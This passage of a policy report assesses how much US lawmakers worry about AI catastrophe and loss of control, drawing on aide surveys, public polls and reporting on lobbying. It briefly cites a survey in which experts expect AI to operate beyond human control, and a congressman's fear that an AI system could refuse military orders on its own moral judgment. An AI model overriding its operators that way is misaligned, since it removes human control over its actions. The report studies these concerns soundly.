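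The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A Democrat who objects to data centers and a Republican who wants faster permits for them count as opposites in the NOTUS database, even if neither has thought about AGI. The January study measured a much rarer opinion and found it in both parties.

NOTUS also showed how much a member's label can depend on their press office. Its reporter, Anusha Mathur, emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Staff for Democrats labeled "critical" sent anxious messages about nuance, and about a dozen of those members, or 9 percent of the Democrats in the database, moved to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "very positive".

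Surveys of congressional staff come closer to members' private opinions. In the most relevant one, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 63 percent of senior aides said it was important to their own member that Congress prioritize legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI development (71 percent of Democratic aides and 55 percent of Republican aides). Fourteen percent said it was unimportant. The survey is undated but refers to an aviation law passed in May 2024 as still pending, so it predates every bill of 2025.

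Only 13 percent of the aides in the same survey thought Congress was likely to regulate AI that year. "Important" is an easy answer to give, and "potential risks" could mean fraud or job losses as well as a pandemic. The 63 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on concern about catastrophe in those offices, and the true share is probably much lower.

In later editions, the questions about AI were mainly about how likely Congress was to pass legislation. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) reviewed five surveys of chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides and included no question on catastrophic risk. In November 2025, 25 percent of the aides thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026. By April 2026, 11 percent expected the current Congress to pass a federal AI framework, while 43 percent expected it to pass protections for children online,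 according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

Another polling group, CNCT Capitol Pulse, found strong support among aides for some government role. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 77 percent of Republican aides and 96 percent of Democratic aides would look first to government rather than private industry to regulate AI. The article's overall figure of 86 percent is just the average of the two parties' figures, and the article does not give the number of respondents. In a later survey, reported in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57 percent supported a combination of federal and state rules, with almost identical support in the two parties, while 37 percent supported federal rules alone. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State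 Hybrid* (2026) adds that the average aide is 27 years old. Because aides are so young, their views may be a better guide to a future Congress than to the current one.

Only one recent survey with any link to Congress covered loss of control directly. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 111 national security professionals. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. Only about 19 of the respondents (17 percent) had ever worked in or for Congress. People who agree to answer 70 questions about AI risk may also be unusually interested in it.

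*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) grouped passages of testimony from six Senate Judiciary Committee hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024, into themes. This method can identify the ideas in circulation but not how many senators held them, and the hearings all came from the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. An earlier review, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), concluded that "many" American policymakers and experts recognized extreme risks, including loss of control. It supported this with selected quotations, which cannot show what share of policymakers agreed.

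### Members and the public

The public seems much more worried about AI than Congress. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports a poll from late 2025 in which 56 percent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, with similar apprehension about AI in both parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42 percent expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years and 18 percent positively, and that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. In an NBC News poll described in WCBM's *Americans have little confidence in lawmakers managing AI policy*, 57 percent of voters thought the downsides of AI outweighed the benefits, and a third had little confidence in either party to manage it. Comparing 56 percent of the public with 3 percent of Congress exaggerates the gap,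 because pollsters ask everyone about the danger, while the January study counted only members who had raised it or answered a question about it. People who tell a pollster they are worried may also never think about it again. The difference between the parties is more informative, since Republican voters seem about as uneasy as Democratic voters, but Republican members of Congress are far more positive about AI.

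### Was a wider concern kept quiet?

The count may be low because party leaders and lobbyists discouraged many worried members from showing their concern. If so, members would sound more alarmed in private than in public, and those with the least to lose would speak most freely.

Some evidence suggests that political pressure affected what members were willing to say about AI. The Democratic offices that objected to the label "critical" wanted to avoid looking hostile to AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's election spending "obviously affects members". Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, openly disagreed with President Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax", but still wanted the industry to take the lead in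 writing the rules.

The better evidence goes against this explanation. Congressional leaders could keep bills off the floor, but their lack of interest did not stop members from talking. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members called for urgent action in early September 2026, even though leaders gave little sign of treating the danger as pressing. Most were Democrats, who had little reason to wait for Republican leaders, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

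Lawmakers also expressed little alarm when speaking anonymously or meeting in private. Solender gave one senior Democrat anonymity to speak candidly about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, and the lawmaker said, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. Republican senators met for their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's warning, but several told Roll Call that they had not discussed regulating AI in depth.

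Lobbying probably influenced which bill advanced more than whether members spoke. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let companies police themselves. Because the AI companies disagreed with one another by then, it is hard to attribute a general silence among members to them.

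### Or did only a few members care?

A second explanation is that the count is accurate, and a few committed members had little support. If so, the same names should appear on one proposal after another, and few people should join when given new opportunities.

Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu, Krishnamoorthi, Rounds and Nathaniel Moran are all on the January list, and each led or announced at least one of the 2025 and 2026 proposals. Some members had long held their views without gaining followers. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned in a 2007 speech that computers more intelligent than people might be a more explosive issue than nuclear weapons. Even at the June 2025 hearing, most of the members who spoke did not ask about loss of control.

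It describes late 2026 less well. Dozens of members is several times the January count, which did not include Luna or the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego. But even 60 members would be only 11 percent of Congress, and "urgent action" ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a new committee. Nathaniel Moran, who had already introduced a shutdown bill, responded to the warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a subject for 2027, when they hoped to hold the majority, so they had not yet had to give anything up for their statements.

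### Concern attached to other causes

A third possibility is that many members were uneasy about powerful AI but expressed that unease through subjects they already knew, such as China, large technology companies, jobs or children. If so, their statements would probably mix these fears together, and measures on those subjects would probably attract more support than measures on catastrophic risk alone.

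Some politicians who raised the danger of uncontrolled AI also raised other concerns. In the hearing transcript from U.S. Congress (2025), Krishnamoorthi moved directly from a film about machines escaping human control to China's "all-out push to dominate AGI". *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website of the superintelligence book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes another politician who refused to vote for "the development of skynet" by taking away states' rights. At the April 2026 roundtable where Crane spoke, other members raised pornographic deepfakes, government data, energy use and the war with Iran, according to the Office of Rep. Min's website. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported that legislators were "increasingly zeroing in" on the risks of chatbots to children, and even Ted Cruz was leading a bill on that with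 Brian Schatz.

It is hard to decide when a member's support for another cause reflects a fear of losing control of AI. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried at the roundtable that an AI system might stop the US military from using lethal force because the system had reached its own moral conclusion. That is literally a fear of a system that disobeys its operators, though McGuire's concern was that the military might fail to strike. A senator who wants to protect teenagers from chatbots may have no opinion about frontier models.

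Competition with China is an argument against slowing American developers down, so a member who mentions China and still supports limits on them is probably worried about AI itself. Nathaniel Moran, for example, wants to win the race but also introduced a bill that could shut down an American model. The January study found no sign of such a worry among the seven members in the bottom row of the table. They are a third of the members it counts as taking AGI seriously, and most of them saw the prospect of AGI as a reason to go faster.
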